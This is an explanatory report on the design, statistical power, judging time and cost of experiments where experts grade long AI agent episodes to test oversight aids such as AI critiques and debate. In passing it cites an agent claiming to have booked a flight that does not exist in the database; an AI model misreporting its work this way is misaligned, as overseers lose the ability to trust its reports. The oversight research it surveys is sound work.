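# Cost, judging time and statistical power when experts grade long AI agent episodes

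## What an oversight experiment on long agent work measures and where expert time goes

Human oversight of AI means people check an AI system's work and can accept it, reject it or send it back. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and agents now take on jobs that would take a skilled person a working day. A checker who lacks the time or skill the job requires can easily miss a fault. Researchers have proposed aids for checkers, including a second AI that criticises the work, a debate between two AIs, and a clearer display of what the agent did. An oversight experiment tests whether an aid helps. People judge AI work under different arrangements, called oversight conditions, and the researchers count how often the verdicts are right under each.

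An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to final output. The trajectory is the full record of that episode. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, it usually contains the instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The final artifact is what the agent hands over, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a code change. The record and the result need separate names because the record can be wrong about the result. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight while the database holds no reservation. The guide also notes that agents behave differently from run to run, so two episodes of the same task can deserve different verdicts.

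### Sandwiching

Many of these experiments go back to a proposal by Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, that no program can score. The proposal was to pick a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then find methods that let the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. This is called "sandwiching" because the model's capability is between those of the two groups.

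In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the sandwiching proposal and defined its roles. The non-experts work with the model and may not use any help from the experts, including existing written material. The experts only evaluate the non-experts' results at the end. This rule imitates a future in which AI systems may outperform every available expert, while experts can still grade the answers.

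In the original version, the non-experts train or steer the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps that arrangement for open-ended work. A user without enough software expertise guides the model, and an expert who took no part evaluates the finished document. In experiments on agent episodes, the non-experts more often judge work that is already complete. The weaker group could also be people who are able to do the task but are given too little time, as a commenter on Cotra's post suggested. This is close to the position of a busy professional reviewing an agent's output.

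### One eight-hour task, start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to know whether a new discharge procedure reduced readmissions. A skilled analyst would need eight hours to merge two years of records, run the comparison and write a short report. Researchers give the task to an agent and save the trajectory. The agent drops 600 patients whose discharge dates are missing and reports a clear fall in readmissions. Most of those patients had moved to other hospitals, and the fall disappears when they are included in the data.

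A judge now reviews the episode under one of two conditions, either with just the report and the trajectory or with a critique written by another AI as well. The judge then decides whether the work is acceptable. Separately, two senior statisticians set the reference verdict, which the study treats as correct. They have no time limit, rerun the analysis, and see neither the critique nor the judge's answer. They find the missing patients and reject the report, so the judge scores 1 for rejecting it and 0 for accepting it.

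The average of these scores is the judges' accuracy, and the experiment measures the difference in accuracy between conditions. The agent's own success rate is a separate quantity, but it affects the result. If 80% of the episodes are acceptable, a judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time without reading any of them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns judges in roughly this position, who see output from an AI that is usually but not always correct. Because accepting everything can score this well, many experimenters use equal amounts of good and bad work.

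### From verdicts to a measured difference

Scores of 0 and 1 vary a lot around their average. Their variance, which measures this spread, is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 75% accuracy, it is about 0.19. The standard error measures how far a study's average typically falls from the average that unlimited data would give. With n verdicts it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so four times as many verdicts only halve it.

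*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve employees of a technology firm to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Each person judged four answers with the existing display of the agent's steps and four with a new display, giving 48 verdicts per condition. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 correct verdicts) with the existing display and 77.1% (37 correct) with the new one. If all the verdicts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, built by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of studies, extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from about −13 to +21 points. The new display could therefore lower accuracy substantially or raise it substantially.

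That calculation is rough because the verdicts came from only twelve people and eight tasks, so they are not fully independent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report a small standardised effect with a wide interval around zero and say that limited resources kept the study's power low.

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the new display truly added 10 points. With a standard error of 8.8, the observed difference would have to exceed about 17 points before its interval excluded zero. That would happen in only one study out of five, so the power is 20%. The usual target is 80%, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used to plan its sample. Even 48 verdicts per condition is a lot when each takes an expert hours, rather than the roughly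 five minutes that study's participants had.

### Why early experiments used short questions

Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could score participants without experts. They call this shortcut a relaxation of the full design. One set of questions came from academic and professional exams. The other tested reading comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Five people per set answered 100 questions in each condition. Help from a chat assistant raised accuracy from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the stories, gains large enough to see without much statistical care.

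Later studies used the same format. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had judges choose between two answers to a question about a story they could not see, after sessions of about 1,000 words. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) collected over a thousand hours of human judging on the same kind of question and needed no new reference verdicts. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true and one false statement, and gathered 507 human decisions.

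The answer keys still depended on paid human work. The story questions come from the QuALITY dataset, in which three to five people with unlimited time checked each question. Michael and colleagues used the hard subset, where all of the untimed readers were right and most readers with 45 seconds were wrong. These questions are well suited to sandwiching because they are hard for a hurried judge but undisputed among careful ones. However, the filter also removes every question on which careful people disagree, and such questions are common in long professional work.

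### What changes when the work is long and open-ended

Long agent work often has no answer key. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, collected professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Automatic grading was too difficult to be the main measure, so professionals from each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Splitting the work into steps does not solve the problem, because open-ended agent work often has no verifiable labels for individual steps either (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

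The evidence is also harder to find. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe it as scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. A changed evaluation criterion or dropped records can alter a conclusion, and the final report may not mention either. Expert graders have to work through the same material as the judges. *AgentLens* (2026), on the evaluation of coding agents, disputes that human annotation is an obvious gold standard for long trajectories, because applying a multi-page rubric to each one is exhausting and error-prone. Its evidence on agreement between graders is only an impression from informal trials, but the complaint is plausible.

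Sometimes there is no settled standard for judging an answer. In an earlier study with the same web agent, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and participants wanted to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price. In a second study, the researchers kept only questions with a right or wrong answer, but the first author still had to decide for which tasks "insufficient information" counted as correct. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This works for a benchmark, but an oversight experiment that follows it strictly will study the long tasks that are easiest to judge.

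Errors in the reference verdict shrink the measured difference between conditions. Suppose the judges' true accuracy on a yes-or-no verdict is *a*, the reference is right with probability *r*, and the two err independently. Judge and reference match when both are right or both are wrong, so measured accuracy is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 2*r* − 1. With *r* = 0.9, a true gain of 10 points appears as 8. If the 71% agreement in GDPval came from equally accurate experts making independent errors on a two-way choice, each would be right about 82% of the time, and using one as the reference would make the 10-point gain appear as 6.5. A majority vote of three such experts would raise that to 8.4, at three times the cost. These figures are only a guide, because GDPval's graders also weighed style and format, which may have no correct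 answer.

For these reasons, good results on short questions do not necessarily carry over to long agent work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether debate and related proposals work on fuzzy research tasks that are hard to supervise.

### The two uses of expert time

Experts can have two roles in an oversight experiment: they can be the judges whose mistakes are being studied, or they can provide the ground truth used to identify those mistakes. Errors in the ground truth make the measurement less accurate. In classic sandwiching, only the ground truth requires an expert. For an eight-hour statistical analysis, both roles do, because a layperson could hardly follow the trajectory, and a study may hire from the same profession for both. A single total of "expert hours" then doesn't show how much time went to each role, which matters for the design.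 In GDPval, all the grading hours went into the ground truth, since no judge was under study.

Researchers can avoid some of the reference cost by preparing the material in advance. Sun and colleagues planted five changes in each of several software projects, and every change passed the existing tests but failed a new test written to expose it. The faults were therefore known from the start, although people still had to check the written explanations. Planted faults may differ from the ones agents produce on their own. Ready-made material is also scarce. Few datasets contained long solutions that experts had verified or marked for errors, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built some in *FindTheFlaws*.

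Other savings act on one role more than the other.

| Saving | Time of the judges under study | Time spent on reference verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each episode under every condition | Same time per verdict, but often fewer verdicts for the same precision | One reference verdict serves all conditions |
| More judges per episode | More time per episode | One reference verdict serves more judgements |
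| Grading only the final artifact or sampled segments | Less time, but the oversight condition itself changes | Less time, at the risk of missing faults elsewhere in the trajectory |
| Automated scores | No saving, since the human verdict is what the study measures | Large saving, if experts still grade a random share |
| Stopping early | Saves time | Saves time only if experts grade while the study runs |
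| Short subtasks | Less time per verdict, on a different kind of work | Less time per verdict, and firmer answers |

Automated scores can be misleading when one condition gives the judge an AI critique, because the critique and the reference may contain the same error. Suppose the model that writes the critique and the model that sets the reference both overlook the 600 missing patients. A judge who trusts the critique accepts the report, matches the reference and scores 1, while a judge who works alone and finds the problem scores 0. The study would then record an improvement from the critique on this episode, even though the critique misled the judge.

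## How long experts take to judge work compared with doing it

The review ratio is the time an expert needs to judge a piece of work divided by the time a skilled person needs to do it. If the hospital analysis takes eight hours to do and two hours to judge, its review ratio is 25%. Researchers usually know roughly how long their tasks take, so they can use a ratio from earlier studies to estimate judging hours before they hire anyone.

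Dividing judging time by the agent's running time gives a different ratio, which is misleading for planning because a faster model would raise it without making the review any longer. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks for AI agents, the median agent run took 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors would need an estimated 2 to 12 hours. A one-hour review would take five to nine times as long as the agent's run, but only 8% to 50% as long as the auditor's own work.

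Judging time per step, which is also not a review ratio, helps predict how long similar trajectories will take to judge, but a step can be anything from a single click to a 200-line program.

### What researchers have measured

GDPval provides the most direct measurement for long professional work. For its 220 published tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the result, a review ratio of 27%. Software logged the review time, and the average covers only the first time each expert graded a given task. At that ratio, grading the eight-hour hospital analysis once would take about 2 hours and 10 minutes. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert reviews every output in an ordinary workplace, the work can go at most 3.7 times faster, even with an agent that finishes instantly.

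The 404 minutes are less certain, because they rest on experts' own reports, which other members of the profession checked. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, tested such estimates by having experts who had not worked on the tasks before do 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70 hours. If GDPval's times are too high by the same proportion, the true ratio is about 33%. But GDPval's summary statistics give a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would make the ratio 19%. A planner should probably allow for a ratio of 20% to 35%.

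GDPval's graders also had a somewhat different job from judges in an oversight experiment. They ranked two or more deliverables, which takes longer than assessing one, but they did not have to read a trajectory.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower ratio. Its 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes, less than 1% of that time, deciding whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. They had the professional's finished work for comparison, and the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful checking, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

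Other studies have timed the reading of trajectories but not the underlying tasks, so they give absolute times rather than a ratio of judging to doing. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025), annotators marked every error in 148 trajectories from web research or software bug fixing. The first annotation took 30 minutes for a research trajectory and 40 for a bug fix. Four rounds of verification added 20 minutes each, for totals of 110 and 120 minutes. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann et al., 2026) summarises these times as 35 minutes for the first annotator plus four 20-minute checks. In the 63 trajectories for which *TRAIL* reports corrections, reviewers changed between 5% and 6% of the steps.

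In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset from 184 records of failed tasks. Three specialists divided up the records and identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They then settled the uncertain cases together and checked one another's labels. This took 84.3 hours of expert time, or 27.5 minutes per record. Ma and colleagues quote the figure as 27.5 minutes per annotator, which would triple the total time. The specialists knew that every record ended in failure, so they never had to decide whether the work was acceptable.

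In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service trajectory and 30 minutes on each coding trajectory. They only decided whether errors flagged by an AI judge were real, and a full search for errors would have taken longer. Pisupati and colleagues also compare the two hours of annotation in TRAIL with the roughly one hour an experienced engineer needs for a typical bug fix of that kind. By this comparison, annotation took about 200% as long as the fix, including repeat checks that made up two-thirds of the two hours. The first annotation alone, which was the demanding job of labelling every error, took about 67% as long as the fix.

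| Source | What graders decided | Judging time per item | Time to do the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable is better | 109 minutes | 404 minutes | Review ratio of 27% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether a client would accept the work | 11.4 minutes | 28.9 hours | Review ratio below 1% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Where every error is, and how serious | 110–120 minutes over five passes | Not timed | Absolute time |
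| Zhang and colleagues | Which step caused a known failure | 27.5 minutes across three people | Not timed | Absolute time |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Whether flagged errors are real | 20–30 minutes | Not timed | Absolute time |

### What makes judging slower or faster

Relative to the time needed to do the work, judging took about forty times as long in GDPval as in the Remote Labor Index. Much of this gap probably arose because faults were more obvious in the Remote Labor Index. An evaluator can reject a project with missing files almost at once, but must read nearly correct work closely.

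Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, deliberately created such near misses. People wrote pairs of almost identical computer tasks and recorded themselves doing each one correctly. Matching a recording with the other task's instruction produces work that looks complete but breaks a requirement. In one 115-step recording, the finished logo contains a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle. The recordings average about 12 minutes, but the company that supplied them reported 1.7 hours for a first review of each and 1.2 hours for a second. Those hours include extra passes to align the reviewers, so they may overstate ordinary judging time. Still, review times measured on weak agents are likely too low for better agents, whose remaining faults are harder to see.

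Longer trajectories take longer to judge, but not in proportion to their length. The bug-fixing trajectories in TRAIL had four times as many steps as the research trajectories (33 against 8), but the first annotation took only a third longer. Annotators spent 1.2 minutes per step on bug fixes and 3.6 on research. A planner who applied the research rate to the bug fixes would have budgeted about two hours for a 40-minute job. The research steps could have taken even longer if Deshpande and colleagues had verified facts outside the trajectory. The specialists in Who&When had to open the websites an agent had visited to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

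Judging is quicker when the judge can rerun a test or calculation instead of reconstructing it from the record. The evidence that rerunning also helps people find faults is weak. In the user study in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants reviewed finished agent runs either as a chat log or as a workflow whose steps they could rerun. On the hardest task, two of the six people with the workflow found the error and nobody with the chat log did, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

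Writing justifications also takes time. GDPval's graders wrote detailed ones, and the logged time covers the whole grading session. But evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also wrote a justification within their 11 minutes, so a brief one need not take long.

Patwardhan and colleagues expect review time to fall as a professional gets used to a task, although their average leaves out repeat gradings. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, each annotator annotated all 15 trajectories of a task, partly to build this familiarity. The same arrangement would suit the experts who set reference verdicts in an oversight experiment, but it is riskier for the judges under study, because someone who has seen 14 attempts at a task already knows where agents go wrong.

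### A search model of checking

A review ratio also depends on how thorough the review is. Lijo describes this with a formula from search theory, which Koopman set out in 1946. Suppose the work contains one fault, and a judge who has not yet found it is equally likely to find it in each minute of reading. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then

1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. If κ is 40 minutes for the hospital analysis, a judge finds 80% of faults in 64 minutes, 95% in two hours and 99% in just over three hours. These times correspond to review ratios of 13%, 25% and 38% for the same eight-hour task. Researchers who report a ratio should therefore also report how many known faults their judges found. GDPval's estimates of time saved assume that reviewers miss nothing, as Lijo notes.

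The formula also gives the best time to stop. Let *q* be the probability that the work is faulty, *R* the minutes needed to repair a fault the judge finds, and *c* the minutes a missed fault costs later. The expected total cost of checking for *V* minutes is

*V* + *q*(1 − exp(−*V*/κ))*R* + *q* exp(−*V*/κ)*c*.

The terms are the reading time, the expected repairs and the expected damage from missed faults. An extra minute of reading costs one minute and reduces the other terms by (*q*/κ)(*c* − *R*)exp(−*V*/κ). The judge should stop when that saving has fallen to one minute. Solving for *V* gives

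*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), with *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

If *q* is below *q*†, checking costs more than it saves and the best time is zero.

Suppose that 30% of the hospital's reports are faulty, a repair takes an hour and a missed fault wastes 20 hours. With κ at 40 minutes, *q*† is 40/1,140, or 3.5%, and the best checking time is 86 minutes. If a better agent lowers the share of faulty reports to 10%, the best time falls to 42 minutes. In both cases, 3.5% of all reports have faults that the judge misses. As long as the share of faulty reports stays above *q*†, a better agent saves the judge time but doesn't reduce the number of missed faults.

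This result matters for experiments in which judges choose their own reading time, because their choice depends on how often they expect the agent to be wrong. A judge who thinks the fault rate is 15% when it is 30% would read for 28 minutes less and miss twice as many faults. An aid can therefore change accuracy just by making the agent seem more or less reliable.

Lijo tested this effect on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. The true fault rate was 30%. When told this rate, the reviewer left no wrong figures. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the 40. People may respond less sharply, since the AI almost always checked either every figure or none. Still, experimenters can remove one source of confusion by telling every judge what share of the episodes is faulty.

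### What a time limit does to measured accuracy

Suppose a share *f* of the episodes in an experiment is faulty. Judges accept the work unless they find a fault, and they never reject sound work. Their accuracy after *V* minutes is 1 − *f* exp(−*V*/κ). The table compares judges working alone (κ = 40 minutes) with judges using an aid that halves κ to 20 minutes, when half of the episodes are faulty.

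| Time limit | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 61.1% | 69.7% | 8.6 points |
| 30 minutes | 76.4% | 88.8% | 12.5 points |
| 60 minutes | 88.8% | 97.5% | 8.7 points |
| 120 minutes | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2.4 points |

The aid is equally good in every row, but the measured gain varies fivefold. The gain is small when judges have so little time that few in either group find the fault, or so much that nearly all do. It peaks at about 28 minutes. Moving from a 30-minute to a two-hour limit would require about 2.5 times as many verdicts for the same statistical power. Each verdict could also take up to four times as long, so the study might need ten times the judging hours. Bowman and colleagues' five-minute reading limit similarly left unaided readers plenty of room to improve.

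A tight time limit is reasonable for the judges under study if the conclusions are applied only to hurried reviewers. Experts who set the reference verdicts need much longer. In the model, they would miss 5% of faults after two hours and 0.25% after four. Researchers can estimate κ with a small pilot in which judges look for known faults and the researchers record when they find them.

The model simplifies several things, and some of them matter a great deal for long agent work.

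A judge's chance of finding a fault probably changes from minute to minute. Judges may look first in the most suspicious places, which makes them more likely to find faults early, or they may need half an hour of background reading before they can recognise any fault. When Lijo tried detection curves with a rising or falling chance, the logarithmic rule for the best checking time no longer held. The more general prediction still held, that too much trust in the agent never makes judges check for longer or miss fewer faults.

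The formula also assumes that the search never ends, but a reviewer can finish checking a short document. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 32% of planted faults with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every figure in the brief. The fitted exponential curve predicts 62% for three lookups and 95% for nine. It fits slightly better than a straight line, but 25 faulty drafts at each level are too few to distinguish the two fits with much confidence.

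Another assumption is that judges read for the full *V* minutes, but many will stop once they find a serious fault. With κ at 40 minutes and a limit of one hour, such judges would spend an average of 31 minutes on faulty work and the full hour on sound work. Average judging time then depends on how much of the work is faulty, so a pilot with mostly faulty work will underestimate the cost of the main study. Judges will also reject work with several serious faults sooner, because they stop at the first one they find.

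The model's most serious omission is faults that judges lack the knowledge to recognise, however long they read. If half of the episodes are faulty and judges cannot recognise a fifth of the faults, accuracy cannot exceed 90%. This ceiling is likely to appear in sandwiching experiments, which deliberately use less capable judges. An aid that explains an unfamiliar method could raise the ceiling, but a study with a short time limit might miss that benefit. The model also leaves out false alarms, which may become more common as a judge keeps looking for faults.

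### Comparing conditions at equal expert time

Many aids give judges more to read. Suppose judges working alone stop after 40 minutes, while judges with an AI critique spend 80 minutes on the critique and the work together. In the example above, accuracy would rise from 82% to 93% even if the critique were useless, because the judges looked for longer. Researchers would attribute the gain of nearly 12 points to the critique, although unaided judges could have achieved it with the same 80 minutes.

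A fair comparison gives aided and unaided judging the same total expert time, including time spent on the aid. Researchers can set the same time limit for both, or ask unaided judges to work as long as aided judges typically do. They can also use the extra 40 minutes for a second unaided judge and reject the work if either judge finds a fault. Under the model, this is as accurate as one judge working for 80 minutes, though two judges may do better if they overlook different things.

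Fixed time limits can hide an aid's effect on how long people choose to read, which matters in real use. A study without a fixed limit should report minutes and accuracy together. Lijo combines them in a break-even cost, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the increase in the error rate. One example uses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 0.245 more wrong answers per task, so the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

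The same division works for an aid that makes judging slower but more accurate. In the critique example, 40 extra minutes prevent 0.116 wrong verdicts, or one per 5.7 extra hours. The aid is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than 5.7 hours of judging. The calculation doesn't show whether the critique or the longer reading produced the gain, so it can't replace a comparison of judging with and without the critique at equal time.

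A practical compromise is to ask every judge for a provisional verdict after 30, 60 and 90 minutes, for example. This measures accuracy at several time limits using the same expert hours, although some judges may stick to an early answer once they have written it down. Software should record the judging time, as in GDPval, because people are poor at estimating it. In a study by the evaluation group METR that Lijo reanalysed, software developers misjudged the effect of AI tools on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

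## What one judgement costs and how many episodes a budget buys

For every episode, the researchers pay for the agent's run, a reference verdict and at least one judgement. They also pay once to recruit and train the judges. The total cost is

total = *n* × (*A* + *R* + *k* × *h* × *w*) + *F*.

Here *n* is the number of episodes, *A* the cost of an agent run, *R* the cost of a reference verdict and *k* the number of judgements per episode. Each judgement takes *h* hours, including any time spent on an aid, at an hourly rate of *w*. *F* is the cost of recruiting and training. A budget *B* therefore buys

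*n* = (*B* − *F*) / (*A* + *R* + *k* × *h* × *w*)

episodes, rounded down. The hours per judgement are the length of the task multiplied by the review ratio. The hourly rate usually affects *R* as well, because experts set most reference verdicts. The equation leaves out the researchers' own salaries and the cost of writing new tasks.

### The price of an expert hour

Some published estimates of annotation costs assume hourly rates that few people able to check a hospital's readmission analysis would accept. In a comparison of several trajectory datasets, Ma and colleagues assumed $20 an hour and estimated that annotation cost about $38 for each TRAIL trajectory and $9.20 for each Who&When record. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost $288 and $69. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, estimates that one human attempt at each of its 110 tasks would cost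 $4,950 in total, assuming three hours per task at $15 an hour, before platform fees.

Advertised rates for specialists in 2026 are much higher, but they vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the job boards of platforms that hire people to train and grade AI models. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour. In law, medicine and finance, individual platforms' medians ranged from $24 to $300 an hour.

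Some specialists can cost even more. In October 2026, recruiters offered $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. A May LinkedIn listing, *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026), sought senior US attorneys for part-time evaluation work. An expert oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). A rate of $150 an hour is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a specialist, though too low for some professions.

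Hourly rates can also differ widely within one profession. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers grade AI-written legal work for a total of 242 hours. They valued an hour at $1,000 for lawyers at two large firms and at $125 for lawyers from a data company, which gave $48,500 in all. That total implies that the firms supplied only about 21 of the hours, which make up over 40% of the value. Much of the work was unpaid, so $48,500 is an estimate of what the time was worth, not the amount spent. It comes to only about $16 per judgement, because a typical judgement took less than five minutes.

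### Agent runs and human baselines

Agent runs are cheap on ordinary benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. The runs used 2025 models at September 2025 prices, and tasks such as handling an airline customer's request are much shorter than a day's work. Depending on the model, input prices ranged from 10 cents to $15 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

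Long runs can cost far more. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model and let them spend up to $10,000. METR valued human work on the same project at $150 an hour, so $10,000 would pay for about 67 hours of expert time.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests dividing the cost of a run by the hours a person would need for the task. If a run costs $100 and the task would take a person eight hours, the agent costs $12.50 per hour of human work. At the same hourly cost, a 32-hour task would cost $400, but Ord found that people disagree widely about whether the hourly cost stays the same for longer tasks.

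A human baseline, in which a skilled person does the whole task from scratch, is much more expensive. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours, which costs $480,000 at $150 an hour and more than $1 million if specialists charge above roughly $310 an hour. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, estimates that its 94 tasks represent 2,420 hours of professional work worth $154,000 to $231,000, or $64 to $95 an hour. An AI model made the first estimates and experts corrected them, which avoided the cost of paying people to do the tasks.

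An oversight experiment usually doesn't need a human baseline for every task. Researchers need only a rough idea of how long the tasks take, and they can check their estimates by having people do a few. This saves money unless the experts who set the reference verdicts have to redo the work to be sure of their answers.

### What $60,000 buys

Suppose a research group has $60,000 to test whether an AI critique helps experts judge eight-hour tasks like the hospital analysis. Experts cost $150 an hour. At the 27% review ratio measured in GDPval, judging one of these tasks takes 2.16 hours and costs $324. A reference verdict takes four hours of expert time, such as two hours each from two experts, and costs $600. The agent run costs $100.

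Each episode gets one judgement, either with the critique or without it. The cost per episode is

$100 + $600 + $324 = $1,024,

so the budget buys 58 episodes, 29 per condition, with $608 left over. The next section works out how precise a comparison this allows.

The reference verdict, which establishes whether the agent's work was right, takes 59% of the budget, the judgement 32% and the agent run 10%. Most of the money is therefore spent before the study yields any information about the judges. Halving the cost of the reference verdict would raise the number of episodes from 58 to 82. Halving the judging time would raise it only to 69, and free agent runs to 64.

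The reference verdict also makes each new episode expensive compared with another judgement of an existing one. With two judgements per episode, the budget covers 44 episodes and 88 judgements. Judging then costs $648 per episode and replaces the reference verdict as the largest cost.

The example leaves recruiting and training to a separate budget. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), each of three expert annotators first completed a two-hour training session, with five practice annotations and a calibration round. Two hours cost $300 per judge at the example's rate. Training ten judges would reduce the number of episodes the budget buys from 58 to 55. If every episode had a different judge, each episode would cost $1,324 including training, and the budget would buy only 45. A hypothetical platform fee of 30% on all expert pay would, without any training costs,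 reduce the number from 58 to 46.

### How the count changes

The table changes one part of the example at a time. All rows assume one judgement per episode and two conditions of equal size.

| Case | Agent run | Reference verdict | Judgement | Cost per episode | Episodes | Per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $100 | $600 | $324 | $1,024 | 58 | 29 |
| True outcome known from the environment | $100 | $0 | $324 | $424 | 141 | 70 |
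| Reference experts redo the task | $100 | $1,200 | $324 | $1,624 | 36 | 18 |
| 32-hour tasks | $400 | $2,400 | $1,296 | $4,096 | 14 | 7 |
| Agent run costs $1,000 | $1,000 | $600 | $324 | $1,924 | 31 | 15 |
| Judges earn $50 an hour | $100 | $600 | $108 | $808 | 74 | 37 |
| All experts earn $50 an hour | $100 | $200 | $108 | $408 | 147 | 73 |
| All experts earn $400 an hour | $100 | $1,600 | $864 | $2,564 | 23 | 11 |

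The largest saving that doesn't involve cutting pay comes from tasks whose outcome can be read from the environment, such as a flight booking that can be looked up in the database. The saving is smaller if someone has to build the check first. A check that takes four expert hours to write costs as much as a reference verdict, so it saves nothing if the task is used only once. If the check is used for five episodes of the same task, it costs $120 per episode and the budget buys 110 episodes, although repeated episodes of one task may give less information than episodes of different tasks.

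If every cost grows in proportion to task length, as assumed in the table, keeping all 58 episodes would cost about $238,000 for 32-hour tasks. Experts might need proportionally less time to judge very long work, but a group planning such a study should pilot a few episodes before counting on it.

At the $20 an hour that Ma and colleagues assumed, the budget would appear to pay for 268 episodes, and running the agent would be the largest cost. A group that planned at that rate but had to pay $150 an hour could afford fewer than a quarter of those episodes.

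All of these counts assume that the sample contains sound and faulty episodes in the proportion the agent produces them. Balancing the two can be expensive if the agent is usually right. Suppose 20% of its episodes are faulty. Getting 14 faulty episodes would take about 70 runs, and each run needs a reference verdict to show whether it is faulty. This costs $49,000. Judging the 14 faulty episodes and 14 sound ones brings the total to about $58,000, which would pay for 58 judged episodes if the sample were not balanced. Planted faults avoid most of this expense, if they are realistic enough.

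### What happens when researchers pay less

Cutting all expert pay from $150 to $50 an hour raises the number of episodes the budget buys from 58 to 147. The increase is less than threefold because the cost of the agent runs doesn't change. However, the lower rate may attract different experts.

METR cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour between two studies of how AI tools affect their speed. In both studies, software developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The first study ran in early 2025, and the second, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, began that August. By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI tools. More developers were refusing to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without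 AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that were to be done without AI.

METR attributes the problem mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI and says that the lower pay "likely contributed". It did not test the two explanations separately. Both the tools and the pay had changed since the first study, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the selection $150 an hour would have prevented. Cutting pay to triple a sample is still risky, because a larger sample does not correct for missing people or tasks.

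Oversight experiments could have the same problem as professionals get used to AI help. A judge who expects an AI critique may leave on learning they must work for two hours without one. If judges leave mostly from the unaided condition, the two groups are no longer comparable. Researchers can reduce the risk by telling candidates about both conditions before they sign up, and by reporting how many people drop out of each.

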